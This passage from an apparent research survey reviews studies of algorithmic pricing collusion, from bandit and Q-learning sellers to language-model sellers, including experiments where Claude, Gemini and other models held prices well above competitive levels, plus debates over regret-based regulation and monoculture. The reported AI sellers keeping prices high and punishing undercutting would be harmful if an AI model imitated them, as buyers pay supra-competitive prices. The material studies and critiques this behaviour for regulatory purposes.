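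In the online appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) derive the top and bottom rows for general linear demand. They point out that this can't be the whole explanation, because *r* depends on the sellers' own past prices.

### Where the correlation comes from

Specialists in revenue management had conjectured that a demand model that leaves out rivals might still capture competition, because its data come from a competitive market. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, examined this conjecture for two sellers who repeatedly estimate demand and reset their prices. They found that the outcome depends on what the sellers already know.

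Hansen and colleagues summarise three cases, the first two of which can be worked through with the demand numbers above. A seller that knows its true slope of −1 estimates only A, and gets 2.5 + 0.4q. It then charges (2.5 + 0.4q)/2, its best reply to the rival, and prices converge to the competitive level. In the second case, the seller knows the 2.5 and estimates only the slope. When both sellers charge the same price, demand is 2.5 − 0.6p, so the seller infers a slope of −0.6 instead of −1, and prices converge to 2.08. If sellers must estimate both numbers, prices can settle at many levels, above or below the competitive one, depending on where they start.

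In their main paper, Hansen and colleagues describe one way the correlation can arise. Their sellers use a method called UCB (upper confidence bound). For each price, the program takes the average profit so far and adds a bonus that is larger for prices it has seldom tried. It then charges the price with the highest total. The program does not use the rival's price as an input and, apart from breaking ties, makes no random choices.

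Demand in the two-price market above has no random noise. UCB begins by trying each price once. If A charges $0.50 while B charges $2, and they then swap, each records 1.25 for the low price and 0 for the high one. Because their records are identical and nothing is random, they make the same choice in every later round. The low price then always earns 0.625 and the high price 1, so both programs drift towards $2. Hansen and colleagues prove that in any two-price market of this kind, the share of rounds at the low price shrinks to zero.

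Noise disrupts this by giving the programs different records. In simulations with 91 possible prices, the competitive price was 0.40 and the monopoly price 0.80. After two million rounds, the median price was 0.47 when the noise was ten times as large as the signal, 0.64 when they were equal, and 0.75 when the noise was a tenth of the signal. As the noise fell, the share of simulations in which the two sellers' prices ended within a cent of each other rose from 3% to 69%.

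When Hansen and colleagues switched to programs that took the best-performing price but chose at random 1% of the time, prices stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. This seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose programs also chose at random. The results probably differ because Hansen and colleagues' programs averaged all past results for each price, so a new result moved the average much more for a rarely tried price than for a common one. This roughly made up for how seldom the programs tried that price, so they learned about all prices at nearly the same rate.

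Hansen and colleagues also looked at the two most prominent sellers of each of 830 popular Amazon products. The correlations between their prices clustered near 0 and near 1, and were higher where demand seemed steadiest, as the theory predicts. Software that tracks competitors doesn't seem to explain the high correlations, since the median was 0.54 for pairs in which neither seller appeared to use it and 0.14 for pairs in which both did. But the researchers couldn't observe the sellers' algorithms or costs, and changes in a shared wholesale price would also make two sellers' prices move together.

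### Correlation from independent experiments

UCB produces correlation because both sellers run the same rule with almost no randomness. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show that prices can exceed the competitive level without sellers moving their prices in unison. In their model, oblivious sellers first try random prices, independently of each other, and then follow their fitted curves. They also criticise Cooper and colleagues for showing which prices can persist without showing which ones sellers would reach from an ordinary starting point.

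Suppose both sellers in the worked example start by trying prices around 1.90. Their experiments are independent, so *r* is 0 and both estimate the slope correctly. The best price on each estimated curve is (2.5 + 0.4 × 1.90)/2 = 1.63, so both sellers cut their prices together. Each seller's data now contain a period when both prices were high, then one when both were lower. That makes *r* positive, so the next estimate of the slope is too flat and the price calculated from it is too high. Baek and colleagues prove that the correlation doesn't fade as more data come in, and that prices stay above the competitive level.

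The proof requires the sellers' average starting prices to be either both above or both below their best replies. Averages of 1.90 and 1.70 meet this condition because each seller would do better to charge less (1.59 and 1.63 respectively). The condition fails at 1.90 and 1.40, where the first seller would do better to cut its price and the second to raise it. With this demand, the condition holds at least 40% of the time if two sellers draw their starting averages at random from a band around the competitive price.

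Sellers that start below the competitive price can end up charging more than sellers that start slightly above it. When both sellers start from the same average price and vary their prices very little, any starting average between the competitive price of 1.56 and the monopoly price of 2.08 persists. But if they start at 1.20, their prices climb past the competitive price to 2.08.

Baek and colleagues also simulated landlords, using demand estimates from the Greater Boston rental market, and rents rose above the competitive benchmark from a wide range of starting points. This makes the mechanism more plausible in a realistic market, but the simulation can't show whether actual Boston rents were already inflated, because it set landlords' costs so that observed rents counted as competitive.

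How high prices end up depends largely on whether sellers keep experimenting. In Baek and colleagues' model, sellers stop after the opening phase, and more random variation in that phase brings prices closer to the competitive level. Wu and Zeevi prove that oblivious sellers who keep experimenting at a steady rate reach the competitive price. When experimentation fades, the outcome depends on chance. In three runs with identical settings, one pair of sellers ended near the competitive price, one near the monopoly price and one in between. Wu and Zeevi also find that a seller that takes its rival's price into account earns more than an oblivious one, which gives owners of oblivious systems a reason to switch.

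### High prices without threats or obvious mistakes

In all these examples, a seller charging the high price could earn more in the next round by charging less. Calvano and colleagues would call this a failure to optimise, which they distinguish from collusion. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) challenge that distinction in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*. They prove that high prices can arise even when neither seller makes threats or could do better by switching to a different algorithm.

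In the main model, the cheaper seller wins the whole market, buyers will pay up to 1, and neither seller has costs, so competition should push the price almost to zero. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns about as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. The second seller draws its price from the same fixed distribution in every round, whatever the first seller does, so it can't make threats.

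Suppose the second seller picks any price from 0 to 1 with equal probability. If the first charges *p*, it wins with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at *p* = 0.50. The first seller therefore learns to charge 0.50 and earns 0.25. The second wins the half of rounds in which it is cheaper, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average.

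The second seller can do better still. Suppose it charges the full price of 1 in 37% of rounds and draws a lower price at random in the rest, so that its price exceeds *p* with probability 0.37/p. The first seller then earns the same amount on average, p × 0.37/p = 0.37, at every price from 0.37 to just under 1. A tiny adjustment to the odds makes the highest of these prices the most profitable, so the first seller settles just below 1. The second seller undercuts it in the other 63% of rounds and also earns about 0.37 on average.

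Buyers now pay about 0.74 on average, or 2/e. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this figure numerically for markets with up to 200 possible prices. They also proved a result that guarantees a smaller effect but applies much more broadly. If one seller uses any no-regret learner and the second earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices uniformly at random, both receive a share of the monopoly profit that doesn't shrink towards zero as the gaps between possible prices get smaller.

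They also prove that these strategies can form an equilibrium, but the first seller's algorithm has to meet a stricter standard called no swap regret. A seller has swap regret if it could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, for example by charging 0.60 every time it had charged 0.80. Against a learner without swap regret, no strategy earns much more than a fixed distribution of prices. The learner is also responding about as well as it can, so neither owner has a reason to change algorithms.

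### Which algorithms count as reasonable

The disagreement is mostly about the second seller. In more than a third of rounds, it charges a price of 1 and sells nothing. Its rival was charging 0.98, so in hindsight it could have charged 0.97 every time and earned 0.97 per round instead of 0.37. Its swap regret, measured this way, is very large. But if it had charged 0.97 every time, the first seller would have learned to undercut it. Whether the second seller made a mistake depends on whether the comparison holds the rival's prices fixed.

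*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) holds them fixed. It argues that the two sellers in this example aren't colluding, because one of them is competing. It reasons that any workable definition of collusion must leave each firm a reasonable way to avoid it, and the first seller is only responding well to the demand it faces. The computer scientist Jason Hartline makes the same point in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, saying that "collusion is a two-way thing."

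Hartline would ban every pricing algorithm that has swap regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) explains why this rule would work here. An audit would catch the second seller, and at least one seller must have swap regret if prices stay high. Requiring only ordinary no-regret would not be enough. The paper constructs an example in which both sellers meet that weaker standard and still charge high prices.

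Aaron Roth, one of Arunachaleswaran's co-authors, doubts that regulators could treat regret as an offence. "One way to have regret is just to be kind of dumb," Roth told Quanta Magazine, adding that this has not historically been illegal. An ordinary online seller might also naturally choose a fixed price distribution.

Roth's objection applies even more strongly to the other sellers in this section. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) attributes the high prices of sellers with faulty demand models to statistical mistakes. It also presents having no swap regret as a standard of competitive behaviour that each firm can meet on its own. An oblivious seller charging 2.08 fails that standard by about 0.17 per round, and a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma fails it by about 0.20. Neither is taking advantage of anyone or could tell from its own estimates that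 anything was wrong.

Some researchers define collusion by its outcome, which avoids the argument. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level, but acknowledges that collusion in the narrower sense requires several firms to keep prices high together. The broad definition matches the harm to buyers, who pay the same whatever the cause, but it gives a regulator less help in deciding which firm should change its behaviour. Hartline's rule identifies a firm only if that firm uses software, and Hartline accepts that prices could still go wrong when a compliant program competes with a person.

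## The view that the effect is an artefact of simulation

Most of the evidence for learned punishment and for linked estimation errors comes from simulated markets, and sceptics doubt that the high prices would appear outside them. They argue that the programs learn too slowly to matter and explore too little, that a small change in how they learn removes the effect, and that firms would soon replace the programs with something better.

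### Learning that takes too long

In *Artificial Collusion*, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argue that the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment learned too slowly. Each round's profit counted for 5% less than the previous round's, so everything a seller earned after round 165 added less than 0.1% to its discounted total, but the programs needed about 400,000 rounds or more to settle.

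During the 165 rounds that count, the programs choose nearly every price at random. This earns them more than the competitive profit only because 13 of the 15 listed prices are above the competitive price. Two sellers that picked from the list at random would each earn 0.280 per round, an index of about 0.50. If the list were centred on the competitive price, they would each earn 0.172, which is less than the competitive profit.

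But the figure of 165 rounds depends heavily on the discount factor. A firm that changed its prices every hour and discounted by 5% each time would value tomorrow's profit at 29% of today's. At ordinary interest rates, its hourly discount factor would be above 0.99999, so profits from late rounds would still matter. Calendar time is a harder problem, since 850,000 hourly rounds last 97 years. Den Boer and colleagues also found that, in a market with only two prices, the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero as they made the algorithms more patient by raising the discount factor towards 1.

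That small market also shows why the learning is so slow. Each seller charges either the competitive price of 1.473 or the monopoly price of 1.925. A threat to punish undercutting works only if the rival's next price is fairly predictable, which it isn't when the rival picks at random. In most of the collusive runs, the programs ended up with a forgiving strategy, which returns to the high price after a round where both sellers charged the low one. With a discount factor of 0.95, this strategy is an equilibrium only once the programs choose at random in fewer than 29% of rounds.

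By then, programs that have both learned to charge the low price seldom discover the high price together, because both must pick it by chance in the same round. That happens about 2% of the time when the strategy first becomes stable, around round 12,300, and less than 0.01% of the time by round 40,000. Just over 40% of runs ended in a collusive equilibrium. When exploration faded ten times as fast, the share fell to 16%.

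Other programs learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used soft actor-critic, which replaces the Q-learning table with two neural networks. One estimates the long-run profit from each price, and the other sets the price. Learning about one price also changes the program's estimates for nearby prices, and the program can explore more in situations it has learned less about.

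Frick ran 100 pairs of these programs in the standard market. They reached supracompetitive prices within 50,000 rounds, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning. If prices change hourly, 50,000 rounds still take nearly six years, but if they change every 15 minutes, they take about 17 months.

The programs' results in that time are less impressive. The index averaged about 0.30, lower than if two sellers had priced at random over the same range. Frick also forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The cut lost money in 36% of cases, where the rival typically cut its own price before both gradually recovered. But the cut had lost money in 41% of cases after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive and undercutting had little to offer anyway. A cut that loses money is therefore weak evidence of punishment when prices are this low.

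Frick adds that the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent. This doesn't show much deterrence either, because Frick averages the gain over 100 rounds. An index of 0.30 corresponds to a price of about 1.56, where the best one-round cut raises that round's profit by about 1%. Averaged over 100 rounds, a cut that the rival ignored would therefore gain about 0.01%.

Another method that Frick tried, proximal policy optimisation, passed an index of 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months of hourly pricing. Slow learning is thus a weakness of Q-learning more than of learning programs in general. But these faster programs charged high prices whatever the rival did, so a competitor could easily have exploited them. Nobody has shown that untrained programs can learn to deter each other within a few months. Frick's market also had constant unit costs, steady demand and no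 new competitors.

### Too little exploration

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin published a different explanation in *Management Science* in 2023. According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin see insufficient exploration as one cause of prices that only seem collusive. On this view, a program charges a high price because it hasn't tried lower prices often enough, or at the right moments, to learn that they are more profitable.

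Some experiments support this view. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* describes a study in which Q-learning programs showed no collusion once they explored enough. In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues found much less collusion when the programs continued indefinitely to choose at random in 10% of rounds.

In other experiments, by contrast, more exploration led to more collusion. When exploration in the two-price market faded a hundred times more slowly, the share of runs ending in a collusive equilibrium rose from 46% to 55%. Calvano and colleagues' three-seller index also rose when they allowed more experimentation.

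The results are consistent with each other if the most important factor is whether exploration ever stops. When exploration lasts a long time but eventually ends, each program has time to learn how its rival responds, and the rival then becomes predictable. Exploration that never ends keeps disrupting whatever the programs have settled on. Too little exploration can therefore explain high prices that depend on mistaken estimates, but it does not explain well the high prices that become more common as the programs explore longer.

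Abada and Lambin also doubt that a forced price cut can reveal punishment, and *Artificial Collusion* gives an example of how this test could mislead. Suppose sellers A and B both charge the high price in the two-price market, and a researcher forces A to charge the low one for a round. A's profit rises from 0.338 to 0.368. In the next round both charge the low price and earn 0.223, and then both return to the high price. A loses money overall, which looks like punishment.

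But in this example, A's rule does not respond to price cuts by B. B could earn 0.368 per round by always charging the low price, but it has not discovered this. Forcing only A to cut its price would not reveal this problem, so researchers need to test both sellers.

The example raises a fair concern, but it probably doesn't describe most of Calvano and colleagues' sessions. B gives up about 8% of the profit it could earn, whereas their programs gave up 0.2% on average in the setting they studied most closely. Programs can't come that close to their best reply at high prices unless something makes undercutting unattractive.

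### Dependence on how the program learns

Sceptics have a third argument from Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who found that prices fall to the competitive level when programs also work out what other prices would have earned. Den Boer and colleagues conclude from this result that "just a little more intelligence" can remove the effect. If high prices depend on one feature of one algorithm, a simulation of that algorithm is weak evidence of how the programs firms use would behave.

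However, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) notes that the result applies only to programs that ignore future payoffs. Threats can't deter such programs in any case, so the result leaves open whether programs that take future payoffs into account would learn to punish each other if given the same extra information.

Frick's programs, like Asker and colleagues', revise their estimates for many prices after every round, but they extrapolate from prices they have tried instead of calculating what the other prices would have earned. Their prices still rose. Revising many estimates at once is evidently not enough to restore competition if the estimates don't come from a sound model of demand.

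### Whether firms would keep such programs

Even if two copies of a program earn high profits together, one owner might do better by switching to another program. Den Boer and colleagues tested this with Exp3, a standard algorithm that scores each price by the profit it has earned and picks high-scoring prices more often. The table shows the index for each owner's total discounted profit (discount factor 0.9999).

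| Owner's program | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

Exp3 earns more whichever algorithm the rival uses, so both owners have a reason to switch to it, although they would earn 0.37 instead of 0.49 if both did. *Artificial Collusion* concludes that firms would need something like an explicit cartel agreement to all use the same Q-learning program with the same settings.

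The test favours Exp3. It covers about 84,500 rounds, and with the settings used, the Q-learning programs were still choosing at random in 71% of rounds at the end. Exp3 therefore beat programs that had barely begun to use what they had learned, whereas an owner might train a program before deploying it.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* studies owners who each pick one of ten combinations of a starting policy, usually a trained one, and a speed of further learning. The programs then compete for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. When both sellers had the same costs, in one equilibrium both owners chose fast further learning and policies that had colluded with their training partners, and the index was about 0.70. When one seller's cost was 0.8 and the other's was 1, the lower-cost seller's owner chose mostly competitive policies and collusion didn't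 last.

So rational owners might keep collusive programs, at least when their firms are alike. But the owners trained these programs at no cost in a simulated copy of the market. Den Boer and colleagues object that a real firm can learn about demand only from real customers. The owners in this test could also choose only among versions of Q-learning.

### Oblivious and informed sellers

Wu and Zeevi instead let owners choose between an oblivious seller, whose demand model leaves out rivals' prices, and an informed one, whose model includes them. Both sellers fit a straight line by least squares, which minimises the total squared error. They charge the best price according to that line, plus or minus a small random amount so that they keep learning. The informed seller predicts each rival's next price from that rival's past average.

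Suppose two sellers have no costs and each faces demand of 2.5 − *p* + 0.6*q*, plus noise, where *p* is its own price and *q* its rival's. Noise aside, the oblivious seller estimates its price slope as −1 + 0.6*r*, where *r* is the slope of the rival's price on its own. The size of *r* can't exceed the spread of the rival's prices divided by the spread of the seller's own. If A's prices vary ten times as much as B's, A's *r* lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so its estimate lies between −1.06 and −0.94, close to the true slope of −1. B's *r* can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, so its estimate can be far off.

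Wu and Zeevi prove a general version of this for experiments that fade over time. If one seller's price variation outgrows everyone else's, that seller learns to charge its best reply, while its rivals generally keep losing money. In their simulations, sellers whose experiments faded at the same rate usually ended up charging more than the competitive price. When the rates differed, prices clustered around the competitive level and the near-monopoly outcomes disappeared. Wu and Zeevi therefore call the high prices "artifacts of exploration symmetry".

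They expect this to set off a race in which each oblivious seller has a reason to experiment more than its rivals, until all of them keep experimenting at a constant rate. Their independent experiments then make up a fixed share of the variation in prices, and prices converge to the competitive level.

Steady experimentation costs money because most random prices earn less than the best one. With this demand, the average loss per round equals the variance of the random part of the price. An informed seller has the right model, so it can gradually reduce its experimentation towards zero and still learn its demand correctly.

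The next table gives revenue per round for seller 1 and then seller 2, calculated from Wu and Zeevi's formulas with a variance of 0.10.

| | Seller 2 oblivious | Seller 2 informed |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 oblivious | 3.09, 3.09 | 3.09, 3.19 |
| Seller 1 informed | 3.19, 3.09 | 3.19, 3.19 |

Average prices are competitive in all four combinations of informed and oblivious sellers, and competitive revenue is 3.19. An oblivious seller gains 0.10 by becoming informed, whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to be informed. Wu and Zeevi extend this result to any number of sellers. Their simulated mixed market produced the same revenues, 3.09 for the oblivious seller and 3.19 for the informed one.

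However, the table leaves out the case that matters most for collusion. Two oblivious sellers whose experiments fade can settle near the monopoly price of 3.13 and earn up to 3.91 each, far more than any figure in the table. Wu and Zeevi exclude this case by assuming that oblivious sellers experiment steadily, citing the race as justification. But an owner already earning 3.91 may not want to start that race. A price cut would bring in more for a while, but if prices then fell to the competitive level, the owner's earnings would drop to 3.19.

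Wu and Zeevi leave the choice of how much to experiment to future work. Conjeaud studied that choice for Q-learning and found that it weakened cooperation but didn't end it. The two-by-two table is strong evidence that obliviousness is a poor long-run strategy for sellers that keep experimenting, but it doesn't prove that sellers will keep experimenting.

### How far linear demand limits the result

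Wu and Zeevi's main theorem for oblivious sellers requires experimentation to be strong relative to the influence of rivals' prices. They simulated 18 markets, with up to ten sellers, that violated this condition by a wide margin, and the sellers still converged to competitive prices. The result doesn't seem to depend on the statistical method, since it also held when they replaced ordinary least squares with ridge regression, which pulls estimates towards zero, and when sellers occasionally picked a completely random price instead of adding a small random amount to every price.

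True demand was a straight line in all these tests. In the standard market it is a curve, so even an informed seller's linear model would be wrong. The error may be small if the seller experiments within a narrow range, where the curve is nearly straight. At the standard market's competitive price of 1.473, a line with the correct local slope also gives 1.473 as the best price, so sellers that reached this price could stay there. But they might not reach it from a distant starting point, and a line fitted to widely spread prices could have the wrong slope.

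Timing is a more serious limitation. The informed sellers in the table can't see a rival's next experiment before they set their own prices. Wu and Zeevi also consider an informed seller that predicts the rival's price exactly, including the random part. Whenever the oblivious seller tries a higher price, the informed seller immediately raises its own. That makes *r* equal to 0.3, and the oblivious seller underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price.

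Both sellers then settle above the competitive price of 1.79, the oblivious one at 1.98 and the informed one at 1.84. In simulation the informed seller earned 3.41, so being informed is even more profitable than before, but buyers also pay more. Software that reprices within minutes of a rival's change would come close to this case.

All of Wu and Zeevi's sellers also try to maximise only the next round's revenue, so none of them would hold back from a profitable cut for fear of a price war. Their result therefore challenges the explanation based on estimation errors but doesn't address learned punishment.

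### Which objections apply to language models

The objection about speed mostly fails for language models, because Fish and colleagues' sellers charged high prices within 300 rounds with no earlier training in that market. For programs that learn from scratch, the deciding test would be to start them in a market with shifting costs and demand and count all their profits from the first day. If an informed seller earned more than the programs over two or three years, slow learning would be reason enough for firms to avoid them.

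Too little exploration could still explain the high prices. A language model has no built-in rate of random experimentation, and it may never try a low price for long enough to learn what that price earns. Researchers could test this by setting both sellers' early prices at random, independently of each other, and leaving the results in the records that the models read. If the models then moved to competitive prices, too little exploration would be the likely cause of the high ones.

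The objection about design applies fully here, because Fish and colleagues changed prices substantially by rewording the instructions. Researchers could adapt Asker and colleagues' test by telling each model, after every round, what several other prices would have earned against the rival's actual price. If prices stayed high, ignorance of demand would be an unlikely explanation. Forcing each seller in turn to cut its price could then show whether the threat of punishment was keeping prices high.

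Some evidence already exists about which language models owners would choose. In Fish and colleagues' mixed pairs, the seller whose instructions encouraged undercutting earned more. But *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* gave owners a choice of six combinations of instructions and past price records, and found at least one collusive equilibrium. Those markets lasted only 50 rounds, and the owners could choose only language models. A more convincing test would add Wu and Zeevi's informed seller to the options, give the firms unequal costs and run for several thousand rounds. If owners still chose the high-pricing models, the argument that firms would abandon them would be much weaker.

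## Whether the systems have to be built alike

In almost all the pricing experiments so far, both sellers ran the same algorithm, and in the main experiments by Fish and colleagues they ran the same language model. Competing firms may well buy different software, so it matters whether high prices depend on the sellers using the same system. On the common-origin view, near-copies may act alike without adapting to each other, and the same applies to systems that share only training data or a design.

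### Shared tools without any adaptation

Sharing a tool can change the outcome for everyone even when no system learns anything. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that hire in random order, each taking one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for every firm that uses it.

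Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a private ranking half as likely and the shared ranking 0.46 times as likely. A private ranking then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival ranks privately | Rival uses the shared ranking |
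|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks privately | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking whatever its rival does, yet both hire slightly worse candidates than if neither had used it. When both use the same list, the firm that hires second has to take the second candidate on it, whereas a private ranking would have given that firm a separate assessment of the remaining candidates.

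Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case exists for any level of private accuracy, under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

The loss in this example is only about 0.5%. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also finds modest harm when firms can choose whether to adopt the shared tool, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk in the hiring market it studies.

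Shared errors can do more damage in pricing. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms that each offer a discount to customers they predict won't pay the full price. Suppose the predictions are right 80% of the time. If the firms' errors are independent, a customer who would have paid the full price gets at least one discount 36% of the time. If both firms use the same model, that falls to 20%. A customer who can afford only the discounted price gets no discount from either firm 4% of the time if the errors are independent, and 20% of the time if the firms use the same model.

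Jo and colleagues prove that buyers lose as the firms' prediction errors become more correlated, provided both firms still follow their predictions. Firms gain only if buyers are sensitive enough to price. Suppose the full-price margin is twice the discounted one and 75% of customers would pay full price. Firms then gain from correlation if less than a third of those customers would still pay full price when the other firm offers a discount. A firm may prefer a less accurate model because that model's errors match those of its rival's model.

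### How alike different language models are

Buying from a different provider doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

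Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more, since models one standard deviation more accurate agreed with others about 5 points more often. More accurate models therefore made more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that provider and architecture labels are weak evidence of independence.

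Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, although some of the answers may have been in the training data. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, but it used different questions and a cruder measure of error. With a correlation of 0.68, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10/(1 + 9 × 0.68)).

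These figures don't by themselves show a common origin. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how much agreement to expect from independent models depends on the assumed baseline and on which models and questions are compared. If a question has a tempting wrong answer, unrelated models will choose it too, so the question itself is a common cause of their agreement.

### One model that advises both sellers

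Correlated advice could also make high prices look more profitable than they are. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) study two sellers who ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price. The payoffs come from Banchio and Mantegazza's game. Each seller earns 3.60 if both charge the high price and 2.00 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.80 and the other earns 1.80.

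The model leans towards one of the two prices. Cao and Hu call the probability that each seller's recommendation matches that leaning "output fidelity". The provider periodically retrains the model on both sellers' results, which shifts it towards whichever recommendation earned more.

Suppose the model leans toward each price half the time and fidelity is 80%. The sellers then get the same recommendation in 68% of rounds. A seller earns 3.02 on average when told to charge the high price and 2.58 when told to charge the low price, so retraining favours the high price. At 60% fidelity, the sellers get the same recommendation in only 52% of rounds. A seller then earns 2.74 on average when told to charge the high price and 2.86 when told to charge the low price, so retraining favours the low price.

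At any fidelity, a seller that ignored its advice and charged the low price would earn 0.20 more than if it charged the high price. The model misses this for the same reason that an oblivious seller does when its price rises along with its rival's.

Cao and Hu prove that below a critical level of fidelity, the model always ends up recommending low prices. Above it, the outcome depends on the model's initial preference, and at perfect fidelity the model moves to high prices from any starting point between the two extremes. Firms that want consistent answers turn down the randomness in a model's output, which raises fidelity. Infrequent retraining also makes high prices more likely if the model initially prefers them, because large batches average out the lucky runs that might have shifted it towards low prices.

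In theory, then, a common origin can raise prices, but the pooled retraining makes this partly a case of a shared vendor. Without retraining, the sellers would keep charging whatever the model initially tended to recommend. The theory also assumes that sellers follow the advice. If they described different costs and sales histories to the model, the recommendations they received would match less often.

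### Separating programs that learned together

Programs trained in the same way can collude with their original partners but fail to collude with each other. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, showed this with Q-learning programs in a version of the standard market with 20 prices. Pairs that learned together reached an average collusion index between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on their costs. The researchers then took one program from each of two pairs, switched off learning and let them compete. Profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there.

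This is strong evidence that common origin does not explain these programs' high prices. The new partners had the same algorithm, settings, costs and demand. Only the random choices made in training differed, so the missing factor was a shared history.

Eschenbaum and colleagues traced the collapse to the many different ways of punishing a price cut. Two pairs of programs could settle on the same high price but respond to the same forced cut with different sequences of prices. One pair returned to its usual price from every situation, while another could get stuck at other prices. When the researchers matched a program from one of these pairs with a program from the other, the two never settled at the high price both had charged in training.

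When the rival's costs also changed, the index averaged 72% below its training level. Further learning restored high profits, but slowly. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* puts the recovery in earlier studies at roughly 40,000 rounds, or about 14 months if prices change every 15 minutes.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found that high prices survived a change of partner when each pricing program's only input was its own last price. In markets with higher costs, these programs reached high prices in training and earned almost as much when paired with a program they had not trained with. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that firms could make collusion robust by coordinating how they design their software, even if each firm trained its own.

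A program that can't observe its rival's price can't punish a price cut, so these high prices fit the common-origin view better. Programs with the same simple design seem to have learned similar behavior that worked with any partner. Their profits fell when they kept learning in the new market.

### Four language models in one market

Language models can reach high prices without having trained together, so the results for Q-learning may not carry over to them. Lee mixed models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each market had four sellers, so the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Lee ran each of 11 compositions 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the results over the last 50.

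In the table, two-model markets have two sellers of each kind. The "unmixed average" is the mean index of the same models' single-model markets.

| Models in the market | Average price | Collusion index | Unmixed average | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | – | 19 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | – | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | – | 14 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | – | 0 |
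| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

The highest index came from a mixed market, so sellers don't need the same model to keep prices high. Mixing had no consistent effect. The index averaged 0.31 over all mixed runs and 0.40 over all unmixed ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Markets with two Gemini sellers scored above their unmixed average, and the other mixed markets scored below it. Most of these effects are uncertain, since only the drop in the market with all four models remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and only on one of the two tests Lee used.

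Sellers running the same model were most clearly alike in their opening prices. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, before seeing any rival's price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers then stayed at 3.00, where each earned about 0.034 per round. By the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.90 would have earned about 0.53 in that round. The threat of a price war can't explain why none did, because each would have earned more, 0.08 per round, even under permanent competition. These sellers charged the same price because they all started at 3.00 and none of them changed it.

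In other runs the models did adapt, mostly at the beginning. During rounds 2 to 30, Gemini and Claude each lowered their price about half the time after a rival newly undercut them. Later, Gemini did so only 22% of the time and Claude 18%, so prices tended to stay where they were by about round 30. Gemini started with the highest price and still had the highest when it stopped adjusting, which raised the price for everyone.

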